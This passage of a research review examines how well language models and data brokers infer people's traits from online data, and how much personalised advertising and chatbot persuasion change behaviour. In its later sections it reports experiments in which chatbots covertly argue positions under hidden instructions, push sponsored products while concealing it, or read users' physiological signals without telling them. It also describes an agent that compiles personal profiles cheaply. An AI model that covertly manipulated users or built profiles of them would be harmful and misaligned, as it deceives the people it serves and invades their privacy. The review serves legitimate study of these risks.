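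The researchers took sexual orientation from a Facebook field in which users could say whom they were interested in. The test therefore excluded men who had left the field blank, perhaps to keep the matter private, although they have the most to lose from a correct guess. Most later studies have a similar gap.

### Language models as readers

Kosinski and colleagues needed data on thousands of people with known traits before their model could infer the traits of others. A language model can make such inferences from a prompt alone, because it has already learned many of the same associations from its training text.

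In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had nine models infer eight personal attributes of 520 Reddit users from comments written between 2012 and 2016, in forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. In their example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%), place of birth (93%) and relationship status (92%), and worst on education (68%) and income (63%, from only 40 cases). GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times faster.

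GPT-4 was scored against the researchers' own answers, which they worked out by reading each profile and searching the web for the harder cases. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who may have been wrong about the person. The researchers also kept only the answers they were fairly sure of, so the test used 1,066 of the 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes for each of 520 people). For the other three-quarters, the comments contained too little information for them to be fairly sure, and the score leaves out whatever GPT-4 would have guessed. A company that profiles everyone has to guess in those cases too or leave the entry blank.

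After software had deleted every place name, date, number and organisation it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

### Personality

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Everyone has each trait to some degree, so researchers report the accuracy of guesses as a correlation, written r, rather than as success in telling two groups apart. The correlation is 0 when the guesses have no linear relation to people's questionnaire scores and 1 when they have a perfect positive one.

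*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) describes a test on 1,000 people from the myPersonality pool. Each had completed a 100-question personality test and written at least 200 status updates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each person's latest 200 updates in batches of twenty and rated the writer on each trait from 1 to 5. The models' ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .29 on average, and at .22 to .33 for individual traits. Earlier models trained for the task averaged .37.

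A correlation of .29 means that the guesses account for about 8% of the variation between people (.29 squared). If a company used guesses this accurate to split its users into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half, it would put about 59 in every 100 people in the correct half, compared with 50 for a coin toss, assuming the scores follow the usual bell curves.

The models also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although the questionnaires showed no such differences. A marketer who used these ratings would partly be targeting people by sex rather than personality.

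Newer models have not done better. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o could infer the personalities of 1,214 Italian users from two years of their Facebook posts. Even when both models' estimates were combined over the whole period, their correlations with the users' own answers ranged from .18 for neuroticism to .31 for openness. The two models agreed with each other much more closely (correlations of .58 to .83). A company comparing two suppliers' personality scores could easily mistake such agreement for accuracy, when both models may simply share the same stereotypes.

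Some of the error comes from the questionnaires. The Italian users answered only ten questions, and people's answers vary between sittings even on longer tests. When volunteers in the 2013 study retook the openness test, their two scores had a correlation of only .50. Predictions from their Likes had a correlation of .43 with their test scores, so they were nearly as good a guide as an earlier sitting. For the other traits, the correlation for Likes was about half that between two sittings.

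Results from many studies fall in the same range. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies, that found correlations between .29 for agreeableness and .40 for extraversion. The language models in these tests are much weaker than those of late 2026, which may infer more from the same posts. But stronger models cannot find information the posts do not contain, and very different methods have produced similar results for more than a decade.

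Income is somewhat easier to predict than most personality traits. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used the Likes and posts of 2,623 Americans to predict their incomes. The predictions had a correlation of up to .43 with actual income, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The Likes and posts also provided some information about income that the usual demographic details did not. Even so, a model this accurate would often be wrong about whether a particular person was short of money.

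### Politics in ordinary conversation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked whether a model could distinguish Republicans from Democrats by their conversations about other subjects. They studied 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had stated their party, and about 1,000 Reddit users each from a conservative forum and a Democratic one. They left out Reddit users whose comments in those forums had a negative average score from members' votes, and collected what the rest had written on Reddit outside the two forums.

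The researchers measured how well the model guessed party support with an F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses for a party that are right with the share of that party's supporters it finds. They averaged the scores for Republicans and Democrats. Random guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect guessing gives 1. From non-political text alone, GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. Text about politics raised these scores only to 0.750 and 0.829. Text about religion revealed more about party support than text about sport or music, and words such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift" made the model more confident.

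Predictions improved considerably with more text. GPT-4o scored only 0.606 when it judged a Reddit user's non-political comments from one forum at a time, but 0.799 when the researchers took a vote among its most confident guesses for each user. Its least confident guesses were no better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. A campaign that wanted a list of likely Republicans could therefore keep only the confident guesses.

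All of these people were partisan enough to declare a party or win approval in a party forum, and the model had to choose between two answers. An electorate also includes people who support neither party or don't care, and either answer would be wrong for them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to the wider population.

### Reading a person from their advertisements

In those studies a model read what people had written. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) instead gave Gemini 2.0 Flash only the advertisements Facebook had shown people. The 891 Australian volunteers filled in a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plug-in, which recorded 435,314 advertisements between 2021 and 2023. If Facebook's ad delivery depends on users' characteristics, the advertisements they see should reveal something about those characteristics,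 even though Meta stopped letting advertisers target several sensitive categories in 2022.

The model inferred some traits more accurately than others. With a little background on Australia in its prompt, it identified the volunteer's sex correctly 76% of the time and chose the correct one of five party-preference categories 42% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. It put 41% of people in the correct one of seven age brackets and was on average less than one bracket out. It chose the correct one of twelve income brackets about 9% of the time, which is no better than chance, though its errors tended to be smaller than those of random guesses.

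The volunteers were not representative of the country, which makes some of the comparisons look too favourable. Always guessing the country's most common party would have been right for only 3% of them. Nearly two-thirds were of one sex, so always guessing that sex would have scored about 64%, which makes the 76% result less impressive. The study still has a rare strength, because the advertisements came from a working commercial system rather than a model the researchers had built.

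### Profiles built by agents

An AI agent can also search for information about a person. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with a name and an employer, searches the web, reads pages and photographs, and uses each new fact to choose its next search. The researchers tested it on 30 computer scientists who agreed to take part, and people checked every fact it returned.

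| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent running on GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent running on GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The researchers put the cost at under $3 a person. The human experts found far fewer facts but made no mistakes, whereas a 96-fact profile that is 93% correct contains six or seven false statements, with nothing to distinguish them from the true ones. The agent could also look up many of the facts, such as publications and employers. The researchers chose academics as a worst case because they leave so much about themselves online. The result is better evidence of how cheaply software can assemble a public record than of how well it can guess something that nobody has published.

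### Why a guess that is usually wrong can still pay

Many of the traits that interest advertisers are rare, which makes a prediction that someone has one much less reliable. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that predicted which customers were pregnant from their shopping. If 2% of a shop's 10,000 customers are pregnant, and its software is right about 90% of those who are and 90% of those who are not, it will flag 180 pregnant customers and 980 others. Only about 16% of the customers it flags will be pregnant.

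Of the 200 pregnant customers, the software flags 180. Of the 9,800 others, it wrongly flags 10%, which is 980 people. It has now flagged 1,160 customers, and 180 of them are pregnant, or about 15.5%. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, gives the same answer:

share of flagged people who have the trait = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.155

If 2% of customers are pregnant, software that is "90% accurate" at detecting pregnancy is wrong about more than five in six of the people it flags. This is because of the low base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. If half the customers were pregnant, the same software would be right about 90% of those it flagged. With a base rate of 2%, even software that was 99% accurate would be wrong about a third of them.

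A prediction that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still be profitable for an advertiser. A flagged customer is almost eight times as likely to be pregnant as an average one (15.5% against 2%). Suppose a pram maker pays one cent each time it shows an advertisement and earns an average of ten cents from each pregnant customer who sees it, and nothing from anyone else. It would lose money by showing the advertisement to customers at random, which brings in 0.2 cents a time, but make a profit by showing it only to flagged customers, which brings in about 1.55 cents.

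Most people wrongly identified as pregnant would ignore the adverts for prams. But Kosinski and colleagues point out that a flood of baby vouchers, even a mistaken one, could endanger an unmarried woman whose family would not accept a pregnancy.

The 88% figure for gay men is an AUC of 0.88. If the model's scores followed a bell curve of the same width among gay men and other men, a cut-off could classify about 80% of each group correctly. Only 4.3% of the men whose orientation the researchers recorded were gay, so about 15% of the men flagged at that cut-off would be gay. A stricter cut-off would make each flag more reliable but miss more gay men. A company can choose the cut-off that suits its purpose, and the people it flags seldom learn that it made this choice.

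### What data brokers sell

Academic models usually work with rich data about willing participants. A broker often has a cookie, a patchy browsing record and a rule of thumb, such as that someone who visits make-up sites is a woman. In an Australian study, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (2019), Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield checked more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers, mostly against the survey answers of panel members whose cookies the brokers had already classified.

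| Segment | Labelled people who really fit | Share of internet users or the public | Times better than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.9 |
| Men | 42.3% | about 50% | 0.8 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.7 |

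The brokers were poor at identifying people's sex, which GPT-4 had inferred almost perfectly from Reddit comments. Shared devices explain some of the errors. In households with children, 37% of the people labelled as men were men, compared with 51% in households without children. The best broker was right 63% of the time and the worst 26%, and buyers had no easy way to tell which brokers were more accurate.

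The interest segments appear much more accurate, but they are easy to get right. Anyone who played, watched or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested in sport. That definition covers two-thirds of the public, so a broker picking people at random would be right about two-thirds of the time.

In a separate experiment, Neumann and colleagues asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's advertisement to men aged 25 to 54, and let each choose its own data and websites. On average, 59% of the showings reached such men, more than twice the 26.5% expected by chance, and the platforms ranged from 40% to 72%. When the researchers checked the brokers' labels on their own, the labels did slightly worse than chance. CSIS was almost certainly referring to this study when it reported that advertising platforms did worse than chance at finding Australian men, but that was true of the labels,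 not the platforms.

One weakness of the study is that its benchmarks come from national figures, so if the survey panel had a smaller share of men than the country, the brokers' results on sex would look worse than they were. Another is that the charity campaign ran in 2016, when tracking relied more on cookies. Neumann and colleagues concluded that broker segments often do not repay their extra cost, except where the advertising space is expensive.

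*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) returned to the subject with five field tests involving 15 brokers. Its main result, as summarised by team member Sapiezynski (2024), is that brokers are more likely to have profiles of better-off people, and those profiles are more likely to be accurate. Advertisers still buy a lot of this information. Slides that Neumann and Tucker prepared on the study list household income among the types of data that firms buy, at 50%, behind age at 76% and gender at 61%.

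### Newer tests of commercial data

More recent checks focus on whether records are linked correctly, because a correct fact is useless when it is attached to the wrong household. Truthset's *Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) cites an earlier study in which matches between email and postal addresses were right 51% of the time on average. The next link, to details such as age and income, was right 43% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an audience in which about a fifth of people are correctly targeted.

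That calculation slightly understates accuracy, because it counts every broken link as a miss. If a broker confuses Dana with a stranger who happens to be a woman, an advertiser looking for women still reaches one. Chance helps very little when the audience is narrow, such as people who have just been refused a loan.

Advertisers on internet-connected televisions also rely on records that link a home's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, to postal and email addresses. In November 2025 CIMM, an American media-measurement coalition, released a test of nearly a billion such records from six data companies. Truthset compared them with the household records of two large internet providers and a pay-television company. The data companies had linked the IP address to the right postal address 13% of the time and the right email address 16%, and they agreed with one another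 on only 6.4% of the links.

Truthset sells data checking, so it gains when advertisers distrust their data. PPC Land's *IP-based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times, Adstra study finds* notes this incentive for both Truthset and Adstra, a company that ran a similar test and sells its own identity service. The comparison with internet providers' records is still the strongest check in any of these tests, because a provider knows which house it connected.

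In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), researchers used California's privacy law to request the data that brokers held about them. Four brokers sent vague guesses based on behaviour, with several age ranges for one person or contradictory interests. One reply contained personal details of somebody the researcher had never heard of.

*Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers filled in online quote forms under invented identities and bought the resulting records. One seller, QuoteWizard, supplied a height and weight that its form did not collect. The researchers could not tell whether the figures came from another broker or were placeholders, and an ordinary buyer would have no reason to question them.

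### Testing the systems in use

The commercial tests mostly concern brokers, who piece together strangers' records from outside. Meta and Google can draw on signed-in accounts and long histories, so the brokers' failures are little evidence of how accurate the two companies' interest models are. The academic results are little help either, because they come from cooperative or talkative people and a test that neither company designed.

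A platform can check its own predictions about clicks. If it predicts that each user in a group has a 2% chance of clicking on an ad, it can count the clicks and correct the prediction, and it has a financial incentive to do so. It has no such routine check on whether those users are short of money or ill, so errors in those inferences can last indefinitely.

Testing systems already in use against verified facts would give better evidence. Researchers would recruit several thousand people, including some who post little and some who keep the trait being tested private. They would confirm the facts about each person with payslips, medical records or bank statements, then compare those facts with the segments brokers sell and the inferences platforms disclose. They would report the base rate with each accuracy figure, and give separate figures for rich and poor people.

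If a platform stores only numbers rather than labels for people's traits, researchers could still test how it treats people with a given trait. For example, they could give a plug-in like the one in the Australian study to people with a confirmed gambling problem and to similar people without one, then compare how many betting advertisements each group receives. A clear difference would show that the system responds to the problem or to something closely tied to it.

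## How far targeting changes what people do

Counting clicks can confirm that the platform predicted Dana's behaviour correctly, but not that the advertisement changed it, because she might have opened a betting account anyway. Measuring the advertisement's effect requires comparing people who could see it with similar people who could not.

### Why clicks mislead

Targeting can find people who are about to buy without changing any more decisions than advertising to people chosen at random. Suppose a shoe shop advertises to 100,000 people who searched for running shoes this week and to 100,000 people chosen at random, and 3,000 of the searchers and 500 of the others buy a pair. The shop also withholds the advertisement from equally large groups of each kind, and 2,900 of those searchers and 400 of the others buy anyway. The advertisement therefore caused 100 purchases in each audience, although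 the searchers who saw it bought six times as often.

Those 100 purchases are the advertisement's incremental effect, meaning what people did because they saw it. Measuring this effect requires a comparison with people who did not see the advertisement but are alike in everything else that affects buying, including things nobody recorded. The dependable way to get such a group is to assign people at random. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) compares randomised trials on Facebook with the statistical methods that advertisers use more often, which try to correct for differences between people who saw an advertisement and people who did not. The corrected estimates often differed from the trial results. Advertising effects tend to be small, so a slight remaining difference between the groups can easily outweigh them.

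A presentation by Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) describes the design of such a trial. Researchers randomly assign each user to a test group, whose members may see the advertisement, or a control group, whose members never do. Code on the advertiser's website counts purchases in both groups, including those by people who never clicked the advertisement. Some people in the test group never see the advertisement because they don't open Facebook during the trial. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because people who use Facebook every day differ from people who rarely do. Researchers therefore compare purchase rates across the whole groups, then divide the difference by the share of the test group that saw the advertisement. If half of the test group saw it and the group's purchase rate was 0.05 percentage points higher, the advertisement raised the rate by 0.1 points among those who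 saw it.

An advertiser deciding whether to pay for profiles also needs to compare the personalised message with a good message sent to everyone. A personalised message may do better than no message only because any decent message would. The profile's value is the extra effect of the personalised message over the general one, but many experiments on personalisation don't include a general message.

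### Personality-matched advertisements on Facebook

The best-known test of personality-matched messages is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people by their Likes, so the researchers used Likes as a stand-in. They searched the myPersonality data for Likes whose fans had unusually high or low scores on a trait. Fans of "Stargate" tended to be introverted, for example, and fans of "Making People Laugh" extraverted.

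The largest campaign in "Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion" advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Extraverted and introverted audiences each received some advertisements written for extraverts and others written for introverts. The campaign reached 3.1 million people in a week and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their audience's personality bought at a rate of 15.1 per 100,000, against 9.8 for a mismatched one. The difference is 54%, or one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women reached. Matched and mismatched advertisements had the same click rate, 0.33%, so an advertiser who looked only at clicks would have concluded that matching made no difference.

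A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched advertisements to people's openness and raised the odds of installing the app by 31%, mostly among people low in openness. The researchers then took over an existing campaign for a puzzle game whose likely players were rather introverted. They replaced the company's excitable text with one that offered a way to wind down after a hard day, and the odds of an install rose by 15%. Only this campaign compared tailoring with an advertisement that a company was already using, and it had the smallest gain in sales or installs. It also tested only one pair of texts, so the calmer one may simply have been better, although the researchers presented further analysis against that explanation.

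In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that these were not randomised experiments. The researchers had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's ad delivery system chose who within each audience saw each advertisement. Later researchers call this problem divergent delivery. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that the platform gives each advertisement its own optimised mix of users, so two advertisements in a test reach different kinds of people.

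An invented example shows how differences in audience can distort a comparison between advertisements. Two make-up advertisements work equally well: 20 in every 100,000 regular buyers who see either one buy the product, as do 5 in every 100,000 occasional buyers. If the platform shows the first to equal numbers of regular and occasional buyers, 12.5 per 100,000 viewers will buy. If only a quarter of the people who see the second are regular buyers, 8.75 per 100,000 will buy. The first then appears to be 43% better, although the wording made no difference.

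Matz and colleagues had shown both kinds of advertisement to both audiences. This guards against one advertisement being better written, or one audience being keener on make-up, but it does not stop the platform's algorithms from picking a different mix of people for each of the four combinations. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, they agreed that such algorithms could threaten field studies in general, but thought them highly unlikely to explain the pattern in their own results. An outsider cannot settle the point without knowing whom Facebook picked for each advertisement. The retailer made more sales per woman reached with the matched advertisements, but it is uncertain whether the wording persuaded people or Facebook found more willing buyers.

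The problem affects ordinary marketing too. Braun (2024), in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, warns academics that tests run with the platforms' own ad-comparison tools are not randomised experiments. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) advises advertisers to keep using these tools if they only want to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings.

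### Persuaders with and without a profile

Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the messages themselves, and language models have made it cheap to do so with thousands of people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a widely quoted experiment in which 900 people debated political and social questions online, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Each participant argued one side for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, taken from a survey the participant had completed. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

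People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without that data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30 in 100 people would reach a given level of agreement after debating a human, 81.2% higher odds would raise that to about 44. Having the data did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

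The 81.2% figure combines the effects of two changes: replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 profile data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates their effect. The paper first reported this difference as statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* in September 2026 attributed that result to a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an uncertainty range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The experiment was too small to show whether the data had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

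*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, found that personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and tested three kinds of personalisation. One put the person's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, and the other two trained models on these together with nine demographic and political details. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no version added more than one point. Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

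Smaller experiments have had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across four studies with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) gave some of its 835 participants personalised texts by GPT-4 and others neutral texts. The GPT-4 texts changed opinions no more than the neutral ones, even though the researchers had picked issues on which earlier participants had shifted a lot. They did not test an argument written for everyone, so the result shows that a personalised text can fail, but not what personalisation adds.

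*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by a language model with ones written by human experts. In the first study, 400 people saw advertisements tailored to the personality traits of openness or neuroticism and preferred the model's versions 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In the second, 800 people saw advertisements with general appeals, such as expert authority or the product's popularity, and preferred the model's versions 59.1% of the time. Neither study compared tailored advertisements with general ones, and both measured which advertisement people liked, not what they bought.

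*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared tailored messages with generic ones using real donations. Participants read six short posts appealing for donations to cancer charities and could give away parts of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some suited the opposite kind of person, and some were generic. Tailoring did not significantly increase donations in the first study. In the second, a tailored post received about a quarter of a cent more than a generic one.

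The table lists the experiments that allow a direct estimate of what personalisation added, with the comparison each one used.

| Experiment | People | Outcome | Gain from personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, beauty retailer | 3.1 million reached | Purchases | 15.1 against 9.8 per 100,000 for a mismatched advertisement |
| Matz and colleagues, puzzle game | 534,250 reached | Installs | 37 against 32 per 10,000 for the standard advertisement |
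| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 900 | Agreement, 1 to 5 | 48.7% higher odds than GPT-4 without data; not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 0.43 points over the same models without data |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | 658 | Share of bonus given per post | No significant gain over a generic post |
| Caffier and colleagues, second study | 642 | Share of bonus given per post | 13.7% against 11.1% for a generic post |

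### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all the other chatbot experiments, researchers paid people to pay attention to an argument. The newest field experiment tested persuasion without that payment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against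 their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved them by 0.49 points, about ten times as much. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the result by an estimated 21 percentage points. The estimate for the hidden campaign is one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

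After five weeks, the hidden campaign's assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of its targets. The share rose to 60% after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Dividing the effect by that share, as researchers do in the Facebook trials, gives roughly 0.06 standard deviations for the people the argument reached, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. But hidden instructions can work once the subject comes up. In a separate test, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it, and opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. About 60% of that shift remained three weeks later.

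Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. Shopping is different because people regularly ask assistants what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a large Kindle catalogue, in which they had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Readers who used a search page with sponsored books near the top chose one 22.4% of the time, slightly above the 20% expected by chance. Readers who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote those books chose one 61.2% of the time.

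Much of this effect depended on the choice mattering little. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, about two-thirds of the readers took the dollar. The chatbot had a large influence on which book people picked, but no detectable influence on whether they kept it or took the dollar. A publisher competing with others would still pay well for that influence over which book people pick. The experiment did not vary how much the chatbot knew about each reader, so it shows the effect of the conversation rather than of profiling.

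### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the studies are compared on the same basis. After the correction, the small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured falls within the range of uncertainty for the GPT-4 debates, so the two results no longer conflict. The remaining differences come mainly from what the persuader knew, how it delivered the message and what the researchers counted.

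In the debates, the large political study and the donation experiments, participants supplied the personal details themselves. A company usually has to infer them, and it is often wrong. If its guesses were as accurate as those language models made from status updates, it would put about 59 people in 100 in the correct half for extraversion. Suppose a message that suits the person gains one sale per thousand people, and one that doesn't loses one. Perfect knowledge would then gain one sale per thousand, but these guesses would gain only 0.18 (0.59 minus 0.41). Caffier and colleagues found that people rated a language model's posts as less persuasive when it had written them for the wrong kind of reader than when it had written them for nobody in particular.

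Some researchers think these experiments used the wrong details. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews the conflicting findings and cites the argument that demographic facts are too crude and that personality or moral values would work better. The 2017 Facebook campaigns and the 2024 ChatGPT studies, which both used psychological profiles, fit that argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each person's own reasons for holding an opinion, which are more specific than demographics, personality or moral values, and still gained less than half a point.

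A conversation may make a profile largely unnecessary. Someone who argues with a chatbot soon reveals what bothers her, and the chatbot can reply to that. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. So an assistant that knows nothing about Dana in advance could tailor its case better than an advertisement based on years of her clicks. Opinions differ on whether a profile would add more in a longer exchange. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* notes that demographic tailoring seems to make single messages little more persuasive, but suggests that it might help more over several turns.

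The wider literature on persuasive language models does not settle how far targeting changes what people do. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference on average between models and human persuaders. Results varied widely, mostly because of the combined effect of the choice of model, the type of conversation and the subject. Only one of the twelve comparisons involved personalisation.

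The size of the effect also depends on the outcome measured. People can change a survey answer for free, but buying something costs money, and they do it far less often in response to any one message. Some of the change in opinion also fades quickly. A month after one of the political conversations, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. No formula converts a ten-point shift in opinion about a policy into sales of a face cream, so the largest effects in this research are of little use for predicting an advertiser's revenue.

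### Small effects on large audiences

Suppose a personality-matched advertisement raises the number of buyers from 1 to 1.5 per thousand people who see it. No individual could notice this effect. It adds, on balance, one buyer for every 2,000 people, and that buyer will have ordinary reasons for buying. If the advertisement reaches ten million people, 15,000 of them buy instead of 10,000, and nobody can tell which of the 15,000 would not have bought otherwise. At a profit of $20 a sale, the 5,000 extra sales earn the advertiser $100,000, or one cent for each person reached.

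The invented advertisement and the real 2017 beauty campaign both raised sales by roughly half, but the real campaign had a much smaller absolute effect. It gained about 5 purchases per 100,000 women, which would come to some 530 extra purchases among ten million.

Small effects are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 per thousand, a trial would need about 78,000 people in each group. An experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss it, so finding no significant gain does not rule out a worthwhile effect. Many small advertisers never reach enough people to find out whether their targeting works.

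A trial that reports only an average effect also does not show whose behaviour changed. An increase of half a buyer per thousand people might mean that everyone became very slightly more likely to buy, or that a small group became much more likely to. If the product is a betting account, the 5,000 extra customers might include an unusually large number of people with a gambling problem.

### Strong influence and hidden influence

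An effect size measures how much people's behaviour changed, not whether they were manipulated, which would mean the influence was hidden from them or exploited a weakness. For example, an openly advertised half-price sale might triple a shop's trade without manipulating anyone.

The book experiment measured how much the system influenced readers separately from how well it hid that influence. After choosing, readers said whether they thought the system had been steering them and, if so, towards which books. The last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting readers who noticed no steering as zero.

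| How readers met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of a search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

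The chatbot that hid its purpose was the clearest case of manipulation, but it was less effective than the one with a warning. When the researchers told readers which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of the dollar fell by about five percentage points after each kind of persuasion, and by one point among people who had used the search page. Most people who had kept a book stood by their choice, but some evidently changed their minds once they knew how they had come to make it.

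Telling people that they are being targeted does not necessarily stop the targeting from influencing them. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings along with political advertisements tailored to their personality (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). The tailored advertisements remained more persuasive than untailored ones.

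A small experiment from November 2026 came closer to what critics of manipulation fear, a system that responds to someone's state of mind without telling them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot. In some conversations the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size from the headset, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. Participants were not told this, so they had no way to guard against it. They rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive, on a seven-point scale, when it had this information. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% without. Because the chatbot received the instructions and the signals together, the gain may have come from the advice on tone rather than the signals. The size of the effect is also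 very uncertain, since there were only 24 participants, mostly Mandarin speakers and all recruited through a university.

### The experiment that would settle the dispute

A large platform could answer most of these questions with one trial. It would fix the list of eligible users before any auction, record its interest model's prediction for each one, and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would see no advertisement for the product, another would see a strong general advertisement, a third would see one written for the user's own inferred profile, and a fourth would see one written for another user's. The platform would have to switch off the part of ad delivery that looks for the best viewers for each advertisement. It would count purchases, minus refunds, for several months, whether or not users had clicked.

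If the third group bought no more than the second, sceptics would be right that personalised wording is worth little. If the fourth did as well as the third, any gain would have come from the writing rather than the profile. The recorded predictions would also show whether the people the model ranks highest are those an advertisement changes most or those who were going to buy anyway. In the shoe example they were going to buy anyway, so an advertiser who paid a platform extra to reach them would gain very little.

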